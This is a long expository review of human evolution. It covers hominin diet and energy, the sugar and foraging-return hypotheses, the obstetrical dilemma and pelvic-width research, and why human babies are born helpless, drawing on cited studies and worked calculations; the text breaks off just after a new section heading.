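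Hunting can yield more energy per hour than gathering plants. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* gives average returns of 1,443 kilocalories per hour for gathering plants, 3,342 for hunting in rainforest, and 16,269 for hunting animals of more than 100 kg with bows outside rainforest. Early *Homo* had no bows, so the last figure is a poor guide to its returns. The paper argues that the first fires served to preserve meat and protect it from predators, because a large carcass could feed a group of 25 for days.

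Meat is also an awkward fuel for the brain, which runs mainly on glucose. The body can make glucose from protein, but only inefficiently and in limited amounts (Brand-Miller, Raubenheimer and Copeland, 2026, *Ancient diets relied heavily on sugars and starches*). A person who eats too much lean meat and little else can develop a form of poisoning called rabbit starvation.

### The case for sugar

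Jennie Brand-Miller, a nutrition scientist at the University of Sydney, and her colleagues therefore asked where hominins got their glucose. *A central role for dietary sugars in human evolution* (Brand-Miller, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) models hominin diets over the past four million years in six steps, from a chimpanzee's diet, with 5% of energy from animal foods, to the diets of living hunter-gatherers in warm climates, with 35 or 50%. At each step, it compares the carbohydrate in the diet with the glucose that the brain, red blood cells, kidneys and reproductive organs need.

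The brain uses about 5 milligrams of glucose per minute for every 100 grams of tissue, or 108 grams a day for a 1,500-gram brain. To supply the brain and other organs, a man needs 150 to 200 grams a day, and a pregnant or breastfeeding woman needs 200 to 250. Before cooking made starch easy to digest, most of this glucose had to come from fruit and honey. In the shorter summary of their paper, Brand-Miller and colleagues put sugars at more than 25% of dietary energy.

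Some press reports gave a much higher figure. Scientific American's *How much of our existence do we owe to sugar?* reports that early hominins may have got as much as 66% of their energy from sweet foods, and that the range over human evolution was 20 to 35%. The figures describe different stages of the same model, in which sugars provide more than 65% of energy for the earliest hominins but only about 25% for modern humans, who get another 25% from starch. The high figure is also nearly an assumption, because the modellers started the earliest hominins on a chimpanzee's diet.

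The anthropologist Matt Sponheimer told Scientific American that the analysis has "a lot of value" but is "built on uncertain ground". He said fossil evidence suggests the diet of *Australopithecus afarensis* might have been quite unlike a chimpanzee's. In Smithsonian magazine's *Meat Wasn’t the Only Food That Drove Early Humans*, the paleoanthropologist Marina Lozano questions whether the model places widespread cooking too early. The University of Sydney's *Sugars may have helped fuel the evolution of the human brain* (2026) discloses that Brand-Miller has a commercial interest in the subject. She has co-written books on carbohydrates and oversees a service that tests how foods affect blood sugar.

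In the model, the carbohydrate available falls from 400 grams a day at the first step to 230 at the last, while the brain grows, so extra sugar can't have allowed that growth. The model suggests that hominins could eat much more meat and still get enough glucose. Men had some to spare, but 230 grams is barely enough for a pregnant or breastfeeding woman. Even this is not a hard limit, because ketones could have replaced part of the brain's glucose in a shortage.

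### More food per hour

In *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies* (2021), Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues compared how much energy human foragers and apes get from all their food for the time and energy they spend obtaining it. They studied the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, and the Tsimane of Bolivia, who also farm. The team recorded the food people brought home and how they spent their time, and used portable breathing equipment to measure the energy spent on tasks such as digging and chopping. For wild apes, they estimated food intake from total energy expenditure, since apes share and store very little.

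Apes spend seven or eight hours a day getting and eating food. Kraft estimates in the supplementary data that a wild male chimpanzee takes in about 1,675 kilocalories a day, or 210 to 240 per hour. Hunter-gatherers in a wider set of societies average 729 kilocalories per hour and spend about four and a half hours a day getting food. The Hadza spend longer, around 50 hours a week for men and 40 for women.

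Hadza men use about 709 kilocalories a day getting food and women 474, while none of the apes uses more than 293. Kraft's team had expected humans to use less energy than apes, because walking on two legs takes little energy and tools save effort. Humans gain about as much food per calorie used as apes do, but they gain it faster. A 40-year-old Hadza man brings in about twice the energy he uses himself, and a male chimpanzee would have to forage for more than 14 hours a day to match that surplus.

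Direct observations of wild apes often suggest that they eat more than Kraft's team estimated, but humans still gain more energy per hour. Living foragers are an imperfect guide to early *Homo* because they have better tools and the energy values of their food include the benefits of cooking. The comparison shows how much humans now gain per hour, but not when the improvement came or how much of it was due to fire.

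### Could food have stopped the growth?

At 729 kilocalories per hour, the 70 kg human in the 2012 calculation would need about three hours to get 2,210 kilocalories, instead of more than nine. Humans had clearly raised the limit on food energy that may hold apes back, possibly more than once, first with stone tools and meat and later with cooked starch.

By the same numbers, food probably isn't why brains stopped growing larger, except perhaps through famines. Having 10% more neurons would take about 50 extra kilocalories a day, which an ape-like forager of human size could get in 13 minutes and a modern hunter-gatherer in about four.

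Extra food doesn't have to go to the brain, either. In Kraft's comparison, farming societies bring in about three times as much energy per hour as hunter-gatherers, and at least some of the extra energy seems to go into having more children. Tsimane women have 9.1 children on average and Hadza women 6.2.

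## Does the birth canal limit the size of a baby's head?

A baby's head has to pass through a ring of bone in its mother's pelvis, and in a few percent of births it doesn't fit. Without surgery, such a birth usually kills both mother and child. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn explained the danger as a conflict between two distinctive human traits, since a large brain requires a wide birth canal and walking on two legs requires a narrow pelvis. He called this the obstetrical dilemma. Researchers have since found good evidence of a conflict, though walking may have less to do with it than Washburn thought.

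Haeusler and colleagues (2021), in *The obstetrical dilemma hypothesis*, point out that the phrase "obstetrical dilemma" now covers several ideas, some of which could be true without the others. To show that the canal limits the size of a newborn's head, researchers need evidence that the fit is tight, that a wider pelvis has some disadvantage, and that natural selection acts on both the head and the pelvis. Washburn also thought that babies get through because they are born at an earlier stage of development, but that claim is about the timing of birth, not the width of the canal.

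### How tight is the fit?

In the 1940s the primatologist Adolph Schultz compared newborns' heads with their mothers' pelvic inlets, the upper openings of the birth canal. In the diagram based on his work, which textbooks still print, the human head nearly fills the inlet, while the heads of newborn great apes have plenty of room.

Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, found two faults in this comparison. Schultz measured every inlet from the pubic bone at the front to the top of the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine. This is often the tightest part of a woman's birth canal, but in other primates the sacrum sits higher and the tightest part is further down, so his method made their canals look roomier than they are. He also assumed that the top of the head comes first. Human babies usually tuck in their chins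 and lead with the back of the head, and many monkeys are born face first. Either position reduces the area of the head that has to fit through by an average of 24%.

The team measured the pelves of 130 adult females from 29 primate species and the heads of 40 newborns, then compared them with a simple ratio:

head-to-canal ratio = area of the newborn's head ÷ area of the mother's pelvic inlet

Humans still had the tightest fit of any ape, but patas monkeys, bushbabies and squirrel monkeys had tighter ones. The squirrel monkey's ratio is 1.92, so the baby's head is nearly twice the size of the pelvic inlet. Birth is possible because the ligaments of the mother's pelvis relax and her hip bones separate during labour, which doubles the area of the inlet. The ratio falls to 0.96, and the head can just get through.

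A tight fit doesn't always make birth dangerous. In one captive colony of squirrel monkeys, 16% of infants were stillborn. But Japanese macaques also have large-headed babies, and in a group of 112 females that researchers followed for 27 years, no mother died giving birth.

Small primates generally have the tightest fits, because their babies are large for the mother's size and their inlets are small. In the team's data, the ratio falls with the mother's weight to the power of 0.247, so a species ten times heavier would have a ratio about 43% lower. Humans depart from this pattern because our newborns have unusually large heads and our inlets are unusually small for an ape of our size, as Washburn's explanation would predict. A tight fit is therefore not unique to humans, but the comparison doesn't contradict his account of how ours arose.

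How tightly chimpanzee babies fit through the birth canal is less certain. A 2024 study found that their fit was about as tight as ours. It measured the canal lower down, near the tip of the sacrum, where the bone can tilt during labour. In humans this tilt adds one or two centimetres to a diameter of about ten. Nobody has measured how much it adds in chimpanzees, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

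### Difficult births in other mammals

In *Humans are not unique*, Grunstra (2026) examined records from wild, zoo, farm and domestic mammals and found difficult births across the placental mammals, which are all living mammals except marsupials and egg-layers. Some species have them at least as often as humans. This is evidence against upright walking and large brains being the main causes, because four-legged animals with small brains would then rarely have difficult births. Young that are too big for the birth canal are particularly common in species whose newborns are large and well developed.

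The records from wild animals matter most because many biologists had assumed that natural selection would eliminate obstructed births where no vet could help. Grunstra suggests that they still happen occasionally because large newborns survive better in many species.

Exact comparisons with humans are difficult, partly because doctors have no agreed definition of a difficult birth. Estimates of obstructed labour range from 3–6% of births in one paper to about 16% in another. Caesarean rates don't resolve this disagreement, because doctors also operate for financial and legal reasons.

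Human birth is dangerous without good care. Grunstra cites an estimate that 223 mothers died for every 100,000 live births in 2020, or about 786 women a day. Obstructed labour is only one of the causes, and accounts for about one in seven maternal deaths in Ethiopia, according to *Reconsidering the developmental origins of adult disease paradigm*.

Grunstra thinks the obstetrical dilemma is real. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (Grunstra, Betti and colleagues, 2023) argues that humans are the only primates to combine a very tight fit in the birth canal with stiff pelvic joints and a baby that has to turn on its way out. Humans are also the only primates that routinely help each other give birth.

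### Does a wider pelvis make walking harder?

Each time a walker stands on one leg, the body's weight pulls the pelvis down on the unsupported side. The hip abductors, muscles on the outside of the standing hip, keep the pelvis level. If the hip joints are farther apart, the weight acts on a longer lever and these muscles must pull harder. Washburn's followers concluded that women with wider hips would use more energy to walk.

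Warrener, Lewton and colleagues (2015), in *A Wider Pelvis Does Not Increase Locomotor Cost in Humans*, found no link between hip width and energy use during locomotion in a small group of American students. Some anthropologists took this to refute the obstetrical dilemma. But Haeusler's team reanalysed the data and found that energy use rose weakly with hip width in women. Grunstra and colleagues add that the volunteers were recreational runners, a group unlikely to include anyone whose pelvis makes running difficult.

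A similar dispute followed Kramer and Sylvester (2023), *Hip width and metabolic energy expenditure of abductor muscles*, which used a computer model of the body and found that hip width did not predict how much energy the abductors used. Grunstra and colleagues also reanalysed those data, which came from 23 women, and found a link between hip width and energy use. Adjusting for body mass, height and walking speed removed about two-thirds of the link, but the rest was statistically significant. The effect is probably small, given how hard it is to find.

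Computer simulations can also test pelves wider than those of real people. In February 2026, the biologist Katya Stansfield and her colleagues published simulations in which they changed only the width of the pelvis. The University of Vienna's *Rethinking the obstetrical dilemma* (2026) reports that a pelvis 20% wider raised the energy used in walking by only about 1%, but the work of the hip abductors by about 10%. Stansfield suggests that these muscles would tire sooner on long journeys, even if the walker needed hardly any extra food.

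In *Testing the limits*, Gildee and Kramer (2026) simulated walking using recordings of ten adults. They made the hips 20% and 40% wider or narrower while keeping each person's gait the same. Wider hips made the abductors work harder, but other muscles, including those on the inside of the thigh, worked less. The total stayed within the normal range between people.

The two sets of simulations largely agree, and they are strong evidence against the idea that wider hips make walking take much more energy. If a woman used 450 kilocalories a day on walking, an extra 1% would be less than 5 kilocalories. Muscle fatigue is harder to rule out, but the evidence for it is indirect. The simulations show which muscles work harder, but they did not test how far a woman with wider hips could walk before she had to rest.

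### What 31,000 scans show

Most earlier studies of the pelvis had at most a few hundred subjects, and they usually looked at either walking or childbirth. *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form* (Xu, Kun and colleagues, 2025) used data on both. It drew on scans of 31,115 people from UK Biobank, a British research project that also holds its volunteers' DNA and medical records. The team marked 17 points on the pelvis by hand in 293 images and trained a neural network to find the same points in the rest.

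After adjusting for height, the team found that genetic differences accounted for 32 to 48% of the variation in the seven pelvic measurements. They also found 180 independent places in the genome linked to at least one of the measurements. So the width of the canal varies, and much of that variation is heritable, as it must be for natural selection to change the width.

The team then compared the size of the canal with people's health, using either the width of the inlet or the subpubic angle. The subpubic angle is the angle under the front of the pelvis where the two pubic bones meet, and it is larger in a roomier canal. An odds ratio above 1 means that an outcome is more common in people with larger canals, and a ratio below 1 means it is less common.

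| Outcome | Measure of canal size | Odds ratio for a larger canal |
|---|---|---|
| Faster walking pace | Subpubic angle | 0.92 |
| Back pain | Subpubic angle | 0.87 |
| Knee osteoarthritis | Subpubic angle | 0.83 |
| Hip osteoarthritis | Subpubic angle | 1.27 |
| Genital prolapse | Inlet width | 1.21 |
| Incontinence | Inlet width | 1.14 |
| Emergency caesarean | Genetic score | 0.92 |

Few of the scanned women had birth records, so the team studied caesareans using a genetic score, which predicts canal size from DNA. A score like this captures only part of the real variation and tends to give weaker results than a direct measurement. For prolapse, the odds ratio is 1.04 with a genetic score and 1.21 with the measured width.

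The results for movement point both ways. People with larger canals said they walked more slowly and had more hip osteoarthritis, but they had less back pain and less trouble with their knees. The results for childbirth and prolapse fit a trade-off much better. Women with larger canals were more likely to have a prolapse, in which the womb or another pelvic organ slips down into or out of the vagina. Women with genes for smaller canals were more likely to need an emergency caesarean. (The link with incontinence narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests.)

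In a separate check using Finnish health data, genes for a smaller canal were linked to labour obstructed by the shape of the mother's pelvis, but not to labour obstructed by the baby lying in the wrong position. Canal size should affect only the first kind, so the link is less likely to be a statistical accident.

All the associations are modest. The volunteers were aged 40 to 80, and the genetic analysis included only those of white British ancestry. Prolapse usually develops after a woman has had at least one child. It could reduce the number of children she has afterwards, but Xu's team did not measure that.

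### Holding up the organs

The link with prolapse supports a different explanation for the narrow canal, the pelvic floor hypothesis. The pelvic floor is a sheet of muscle and connective tissue across the bottom of the pelvis. In four-legged mammals it is vertical and mostly helps to move the tail. In humans it is horizontal and holds up the abdominal organs and, during pregnancy, the baby. A larger canal leaves a wider gap for this sheet to span, so it gives way more easily.

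Part of the sheet attaches to the ischial spines, two bony points that narrow the canal from either side. They are much more prominent in humans than in chimpanzees, according to *New Publication: Human evolution and the obstetrical dilemma* (2026), from the Austrian research institute KLI. *Assessing the role of the pelvic canal in supporting the gut* notes that they point inward in men as well as women. This would be expected if the spines help to hold up the organs, since both sexes need that support.

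In rich countries today, prolapse is mostly a treatable nuisance. Grunstra and colleagues think it was often severely disabling or even fatal in the past, and still is in many poor countries. That is plausible, but nobody can measure how many fewer children early humans had because of it.

### Neanderthal pelves

Neanderthals walked upright and had large-headed babies, but their pelvises were shaped differently from ours. In *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*, Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues (2026) reconstructed two unusually complete Neanderthal pelvises, one from an infant of about 18 months (Dederiyeh Cave, Syria) and one from a young woman (Sima de las Palomas, Spain). The team scanned the woman's crushed pelvis, removed the rock digitally, fitted the fragments together and filled gaps by mirroring the other side. They compared her pelvis with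 those of another Neanderthal woman, a Neanderthal man and 112 living adults.

The parts of the pelvis that matter for walking differed between the two species. Neanderthal hip sockets sat farther back, and the muscles that swing the leg forward and back had shorter levers. The birth canals were much more similar in size, and in both species women had larger canals than men, by a similar amount. If walking had determined the size of the canal, it should have changed along with the rest of the hip.

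The study also found evidence against the original dilemma's assumption that a wider canal pushes the hip joints apart. For a pelvis of the same size, women's hip joints are no farther apart than men's, even though women have wider canals. The extra room comes partly from smaller heads on the thigh bones and thinner bone beside the canal. So evolution can enlarge the canal to some extent without making the hips wider.

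Zollikofer and colleagues conclude that for at least several hundred thousand years the main conflict has been between childbirth and support for the organs, rather than between childbirth and walking. They had only three adult Neanderthals, though. The fossils weaken the case that walking constrained the birth canal, but they don't show directly that the pelvic floor did, because soft tissue doesn't fossilise. Humans and Neanderthals may also simply have inherited similar canals from a common ancestor.

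Researchers also disagree about whether the shape of the canal matters. Stansfield, Fischer and colleagues argue in *The evolution of pelvic canal shape and rotational birth in humans* (2021) that the lower canal supports the organs better if it is longer from front to back. If the inlet had the same shape, the baby would not have to turn during birth, but upright posture would be less stable. Zollikofer and colleagues think size matters more than shape, partly because the shape of the lower canal varies widely among women and tends to be rounder in women than in men.

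### Why obstructed births persist

Natural selection ought to reduce obstructed births, since the mothers and babies who die in them leave no descendants. Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues (2016), in *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans*, offer an explanation of why it has not eliminated them. Their model uses a single quantity, D:

D = size of the newborn − size of the mother's birth canal

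When D is below zero, the baby fits. In the model, fitness (the average number of offspring) rises steadily as D approaches zero, because larger babies survive better and smaller canals support the organs better. Once D passes zero, the baby gets stuck and fitness drops to nothing. The best D for any one birth is therefore right at the limit of what fits. But births vary, and if the average D were at that limit, half of babies would get stuck.

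Suppose that fitness is 1 at the edge and falls by 0.1 for each standard deviation of spare room. (A standard deviation measures how much births vary, and about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average.) The table shows what happens to three populations that differ only in their average spare room:

| Average spare room (standard deviations) | Births in which the baby is stuck | Average fitness |
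|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 0.73 |
| 1.7 | 4.5% | 0.78 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 0.74 |

The middle row is Mitteroecker and colleagues' example, and it has the highest average fitness possible under these assumptions. Moving from 1.7 to 2.5 would prevent about 39 obstructed births in every thousand. Each birth rescued this way would have a fitness of a little under 1, for a total gain of about 37. But the other 955 births would each lose 0.08, a total of 76, because their babies would be smaller or their mothers' canals wider than they need to be. Average fitness would fall, so selection would bring the obstructed births back.

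In this model, obstructed births become rarer only if the advantage of a tight fit shrinks or if D varies less. D varies less when women who tend to have large-headed babies also have large canals, and there is some evidence that they do. Xu and colleagues found a genetic correlation of 0.22 between adults' head width and the width of the pelvic inlet. Wells, Bezerra and colleagues scanned 68 young women of South Asian ancestry and found that those with larger heads and organs tended to have larger pelves (*Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis*, 2026). Women with more body fat did not tend to have larger pelves, although a mother's weight can make her baby larger.

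The cliff-edge model shows that fairly weak selection would be enough for obstructed births to persist. It doesn't show that such selection exists, because Mitteroecker and colleagues worked out its strength from the rate of obstructed births they wanted to explain. Evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as the better survival of heavier babies and the risk of prolapse. The predicted rate also depends heavily on the assumptions. When the model includes men, who don't die in childbirth, the same advantage of 0.1 gives a rate of 11.1% instead of 4.5%. The model also doesn't show whether selection favours larger babies, smaller canals or both.

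### Have caesareans changed the balance?

Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died because the baby was too large for the birth canal. Mitteroecker and colleagues predicted that such babies would therefore become more common, and that a few decades of routine surgery had already raised the rate by 10 to 20%. This increase is relative, so a rate of 3% would become 3.3 to 3.6%.

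In a letter, *Are human heads getting larger?* (2017), the obstetrician Richard Grossman objected that the paper gave no evidence that newborns' heads had grown. Doctors also perform more caesareans now for other reasons, including obesity, fear of lawsuits and the decline of forceps deliveries. He also doubted that there is a sharp edge, since many women can deliver without surgery if doctors let them push for longer, though with more risk to the baby.

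His point about heads is not decisive, because birth canals could have become smaller instead, and such a small change would be hard to detect. A bigger difficulty is that caesareans are also done for other reasons, so rising rates can't confirm the prediction.

A February 2026 study by Mitteroecker and others looked for the change in birth records, comparing Swiss births from 1896 to 1939 with French births from 2011 to 2013. Watson and colleagues report that the share of births with a high-risk combination of head and pelvis rose from 0.05% to 14.6%. KLI's *New Publication: Over the edge* (2026), which describes the study, calls this strong support for the model.

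The increase is far too large for the model to explain. The model predicted a rise of 10 to 20%, but the actual increase was nearly 300-fold in about four generations. Most of it must have other causes, such as better nutrition in pregnancy or differences between the two countries and their records. Any genetic effect of caesareans would be hard to detect within such a large change.

### A boundary that can evolve

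Some critics reject the obstetrical dilemma. They argue that diet, poor birth positions and unnecessary medical intervention make modern births harder than they need to be, and they worry that calling women's bodies badly designed encourages more intervention. Grunstra and colleagues agree that these factors affect births, but argue that selection on the pelvis is still needed to explain why women have larger pelvic canals than men in every population studied, even though men are bigger. Among primates and other placental mammals, this difference between the sexes is greater in species with relatively large newborns.

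The critics seem to be right that a wider pelvis wastes little energy in walking. The defenders have the better evidence on the broader claim that selection favors a wider birth canal for some reasons and a narrower one for others. But that claim has become harder to test, because its supporters can argue that a wide pelvis causes problems with the pelvic floor, posture or muscle fatigue instead of walking. Failing to find one of these disadvantages is now only weak evidence against the claim.

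Whatever keeps the canal narrow, it isn't a lack of genetic variation. Suppose that wider canals became an advantage, so that the average mother had a canal a tenth of a standard deviation wider than the average woman's. With a heritability of 40%, and with fathers contributing half the genes but under no such selection, the next generation's canals would be wider by:

0.1 × 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.02 standard deviations

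At that rate the average would move by two standard deviations in 100 generations, or about 3,000 years. This is a rough calculation, but human brains grew over a period hundreds of times longer. If a larger head at birth had been enough of an advantage, the canal could probably have widened, though this would have caused more prolapses.

The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head in any one generation. It limits the size of the adult brain much less, because, according to *Take it to the limit*, a human newborn's brain is 28% of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43% in other primates.

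## Why are human babies born helpless, and does the timing of birth limit adult brain size?

Biologists call a newborn animal precocial if it can see and move about soon after birth, as a foal can, and altricial if it is helpless, like a newborn mouse. Most primates are precocial. Human babies have open eyes and working senses, but they can't cling to their mothers as young apes do. The zoologist Adolf Portmann called this condition secondary altriciality because it evolved in a lineage whose infants had been more developed at birth.

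The usual measure is the brain's size at birth as a share of its adult size. This is under 30% in humans and about 40% in chimpanzees, according to *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues, 2012). Portmann estimated that a human pregnancy would have to last 18 to 21 months to produce a baby as mentally developed as a newborn chimpanzee.

Washburn claimed that human babies are born at an earlier stage of development, but Xu and colleagues point out that he never said what he meant by an earlier stage. Many researchers took him to mean that pregnancy had become shorter.

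### Human pregnancy is not short

Pregnancy lasts 38 to 40 weeks in humans, 37 to 38 in gorillas and orangutans, and 32 in chimpanzees. Larger primates tend to have longer pregnancies, so Dunsworth and colleagues adjusted for the mother's body mass when they compared 21 species. Human pregnancy was 37 days longer than expected. Human newborns are also large, and their brains are 47% larger than those of newborn gorillas.

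Human pregnancy looks short when compared with brain size. *An Evolutionary Genomic Approach to Identify Genes Involved in Human Birth Timing* argues that this is the right comparison, because the length of pregnancy should follow brain size rather than body size. Dunsworth and colleagues object that almost any human trait looks small next to the adult human brain. The two findings are compatible, because pregnancy could have lengthened a little while the brain tripled. It would then be short for our brain size even though evolution had not shortened it.

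If a narrow birth canal favoured early birth, women with genes for narrower canals might have shorter pregnancies. Xu and colleagues looked for this in living people and found no association between the length of pregnancy and any of seven pelvic measurements. This is only indirect evidence about the distant past, but it doesn't support the older account. Grunstra and colleagues, who defend the obstetrical dilemma, accept that human pregnancy is not shortened, but they think the canal was probably one of several influences on its length.

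### Does the mother run out of energy?

Dunsworth and colleagues proposed a different limit, the mother's energy supply, in their energetics of gestation and growth hypothesis. People can burn energy at several times their resting rate for a day, but not for months. By the sixth month of pregnancy, a woman uses about twice as much energy as she used at rest before she was pregnant, and her use then levels off. The fetus's needs keep rising, and by nine months they are close to pushing her above 2.1 times her earlier resting rate, which Dunsworth and colleagues take to be about the most she can sustain. They propose that labour begins when the fetus needs more energy than she can supply. After birth the baby grows more slowly, which keeps her energy use within the limit.

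By their figures, a human baby born with a brain as developed as a newborn chimpanzee's would resemble a seven-month-old infant, so pregnancy would last about 16 months. Its mother would have to exceed the limit to carry it that long.

They think the pelvis could have adapted to such a baby by widening about 3 cm. That estimate assumes a newborn brain of 640 cc, which is 40% of an adult brain of 1,600 cc. The average adult brain is 1,350 cc, and 40% of that is 540 cc, so the pelvis would need to widen less.

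The limit of 2.1 times the resting rate came from a study of only 12 British women. *Take it to the limit* pooled 12 studies of 303 women in eight countries and found that the highest average energy use in each study ranged from 1.86 to 2.39 times the resting rate, exceeding 2.1 in four of them. In most studies, energy use was still rising late in pregnancy, with no sign of levelling off. The large differences in energy use were not associated with differences in the timing of birth.

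The paper also calculates how big a baby would have to be for its mother to reach the limit. At 2.1 times her resting rate, a mother can use about 750 kilocalories a day more than she did before pregnancy. An average newborn of 3.35 kg needs only about 300 kilocalories a day just before birth, and one that needed 750 would weigh 4.9 kg. The calculation overstates how big a baby could be, because it assumes that all the extra energy goes to the fetus. A pregnant woman also needs energy to carry more weight and store fat, so a baby smaller than 4.9 kg could bring her to the limit.

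Research on athletes suggests that the general human limit is higher than 2.1 times the resting rate. An earlier study had proposed that people can sustain about 10 times the resting rate for one day, but only about 2.5 times for 28 weeks or more. In *Ultra-endurance athletes and the metabolic ceiling* (2025), Best, Sadhir and colleagues tested this on 14 elite athletes, 12 of them men. They measured energy use during races and training weeks with doubly labelled water, then used training records to estimate it over longer periods. Over 30 weeks, the athletes averaged 2.43 times the resting rate. Four exceeded 2.5, and the highest reached 2.74. Elite athletes are, however, a poor guide to what pregnant women can sustain.

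Mothers also use more energy when breastfeeding than when pregnant, so a shortage of energy at nine months can't be the whole explanation. An earlier version of the hypothesis was that the placenta could not deliver enough fat to the fetus, but later experiments showed that fatty acids cross it quickly. The mother's metabolism may still influence how fast a fetus grows, but the evidence that a fixed energy limit triggers birth is weak.

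The energy and pelvis explanations could both be right. *Reconsidering the developmental origins of adult disease paradigm* proposes that natural selection has coordinated the growth of the fetus with both its mother's metabolism and the size of her pelvis. If so, genes for a smaller pelvis should lead to smaller babies and shorter pregnancies. Xu and colleagues found that women with genes for narrower birth canals had lighter babies, but did not find that they had shorter pregnancies.

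### Undeveloped newborns or large adults?

A low share of adult brain size at birth can mean that the newborn's brain is small or that the adult's is large. *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* (Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues, 2023) compared 140 species of placental mammals, including 44 primates. Humans had the lowest share of any primate, slightly under 25%, though the averages for rodents and carnivores were about the same. The human share was low because the adult brain was larger than expected, not because the newborn brain was smaller than expected.

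They then estimated how far brain development has progressed at birth. Other researchers had found that 215 events in brain development, such as the formation of particular groups of neurons, happen in much the same order in different mammals. Each event has a score from 0 for the earliest to 1 for the latest. On this scale, humans are born at 0.695 and the other great apes between 0.728 and 0.756. These birth scores are estimates from a model, not observations of newborns' brains, but they suggest that a human would need only about seven more weeks in the womb to reach the stage at which other great apes are born.

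Estimates of how early we are born therefore depend heavily on what researchers compare. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues, 2025) cites another low estimate, from a model that predicts the length of pregnancy from brain size, body mass and way of life.

| What the comparison uses | Length of pregnancy a human would need (months) |
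|---|---|
| Portmann's estimate of neurological and mental development | 18–21 |
| A newborn brain at 40% of adult size | 16 |
| Brain size, body mass and way of life | 11 |
| The sequence of events in brain development | 10.7 |

The last figure is the most direct evidence about development. The 40% standard is based on brain size, and Gómez-Robles and colleagues found no clear link among primates between the percentage of adult brain size reached by birth and the newborn's stage of development.

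Only 13 of the 215 events seem to have moved from before birth to after it during hominin evolution. Nearly all 13 involve the start of myelination, in which nerve fibres gain a fatty coating that speeds their signals. In a standard test of newborn behaviour, captive chimpanzees in their first month differed from human babies on just one of 25 traits, muscle tone. Human babies seem so helpless mainly because their movement develops slowly. Their brains are slightly less developed at birth because a larger brain takes longer to build.

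### Growth after birth

An adult's brain size is the sum of two amounts:

adult brain volume = volume at birth + growth after birth

Suppose that the birth canal fixed the newborn brain at 375 cc, the middle of the usual human range of 350 to 400 cc. The adult brain could still end up at very different sizes:

| Growth after birth (cc) | Adult brain (cc) | Share of adult size at birth |
|---|---|---|
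| 497 | 872 | 43%, the average for other primates |
| 563 | 938 | 40%, as in chimpanzees |
| 975 | 1,350 | 28%, as in living people |
| 1,110 | 1,485 | 25% |
| 1,500 | 1,875 | 20% |

If a human newborn's brain followed the growth pattern of a chimpanzee's, it would reach about the size of an average *Homo erectus* brain. An adult brain 10% larger than ours would require 14% more growth after birth, but no change in the newborn's head. A limit on the size of the newborn's head therefore does not by itself limit the size of the adult brain.

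Marsupials are an extreme case of early birth. *Postnatal and Adult Neurogenesis in Mammals, Including Marsupials* describes how they are born after a pregnancy of 12 days to five weeks, with brains at a very early stage of development. Almost all their brain growth happens after birth. Yet their adult brains are comparable in size to those of placental mammals with similar bodies, according to *Divergent patterns of cranial suture fusion in marsupial and placental mammals*. This supports the idea that early birth doesn't limit adult brain size, but no marsupial has a brain nearly as large as ours, so the comparison can't show whether the idea holds for brains of human size.

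Neanderthals are a closer comparison. *On the antiquity of language* reports that Neanderthal and modern human newborns had brains of similar size, but that the brains seem to have grown differently after birth. The average adult Neanderthal brain was slightly larger than the average for living people.

Researchers disagree about when hominins began to rely on so much brain growth after birth. *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* simulated births through reconstructed australopith pelvises. Most succeeded with a newborn brain of 110 grams, about a quarter of adult size, but none did with one of 180 grams, about 40%. The results suggest that this reliance began before brains grew large. *Obstetrical Constraints and the Origin of Extended Postnatal Brain Maturation* reached a similar conclusion by another method. *Brain structure and function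 in Homo naledi* argues instead that fast brain growth after birth was probably absent in australopiths and evolved with the larger brains of *Homo erectus*.

On either view, the size of the newborn's brain has increased during human evolution. A human newborn's brain is at least twice the size of an australopith newborn's, so the limit set by the birth canal must have risen too.

### How the newborn's head could still matter

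Birth would limit adult brain size more strongly if evolution could not easily enlarge the adult brain without also enlarging the newborn's. The two sizes rise almost in proportion across primates, but humans already depart from this pattern, so the link is not rigid. If a 10% increase in the adult brain did enlarge the newborn's brain in proportion, the newborn's would grow from 375 to about 413 cc. If the brain were a sphere, its diameter would increase by about 3%, or 3 mm. The fit is so tight that even this would obstruct more births until the birth canal widened.

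A baby may also need to reach a certain stage of development before it can safely leave the womb. A larger brain would take longer to reach that stage. If pregnancy could not last longer, and the birth canal or the mother's energy supply prevented faster growth before birth, this requirement would limit adult brain size.

Being born too early can be harmful. Burkart and colleagues describe a study of 1.2 million Danish children in which those born earlier had lower school grades at 15 or 16, even after the researchers adjusted for illness and family background. Among about 227,000 young men from the same population, those born earlier also had lower IQ scores at 18. This counts against Portmann's idea that early birth evolved because it gives the brain more to learn from. It is weaker evidence that the timing of birth limits adult brain size, because premature babies are born before the stage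 evolution has prepared them for, whereas a species that evolved a slightly earlier birth could adapt to it.

Lengthening pregnancy might not be easy either. Gómez-Robles and colleagues calculated the ratio of the change in each branch of the mammal family tree to the change expected without selection. A 10.7-month human pregnancy would require a ratio of 3.5, while the highest they found among primates was 2.05. A 16-month pregnancy would require 8.02, which is higher than in any mammal they studied, though not necessarily impossible.

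Finally, the newborn's head size would matter more if growth after birth were also limited, because a brain that was small at birth could not then catch up. The skull leaves plenty of time for early growth, since the soft gaps between its bones don't close until 18 months to two years after birth, according to *Unique Aspects of Human Placentation*. A child's need for food and care while its brain is growing may be a tighter limit.

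## What does a large brain cost a child and its parents?

A five-year-old's brain is nearly full-sized, but the child's body weighs less than a third of an adult's. The brain therefore takes a much larger share of a child's energy than the 20% or so it takes in an adult, and other people have to provide most of the child's food. Large-brained primates also mature later and give birth less often. For an ape-like ancestor, this slow breeding may have limited brain size more than the need for food did.

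### The brain at five

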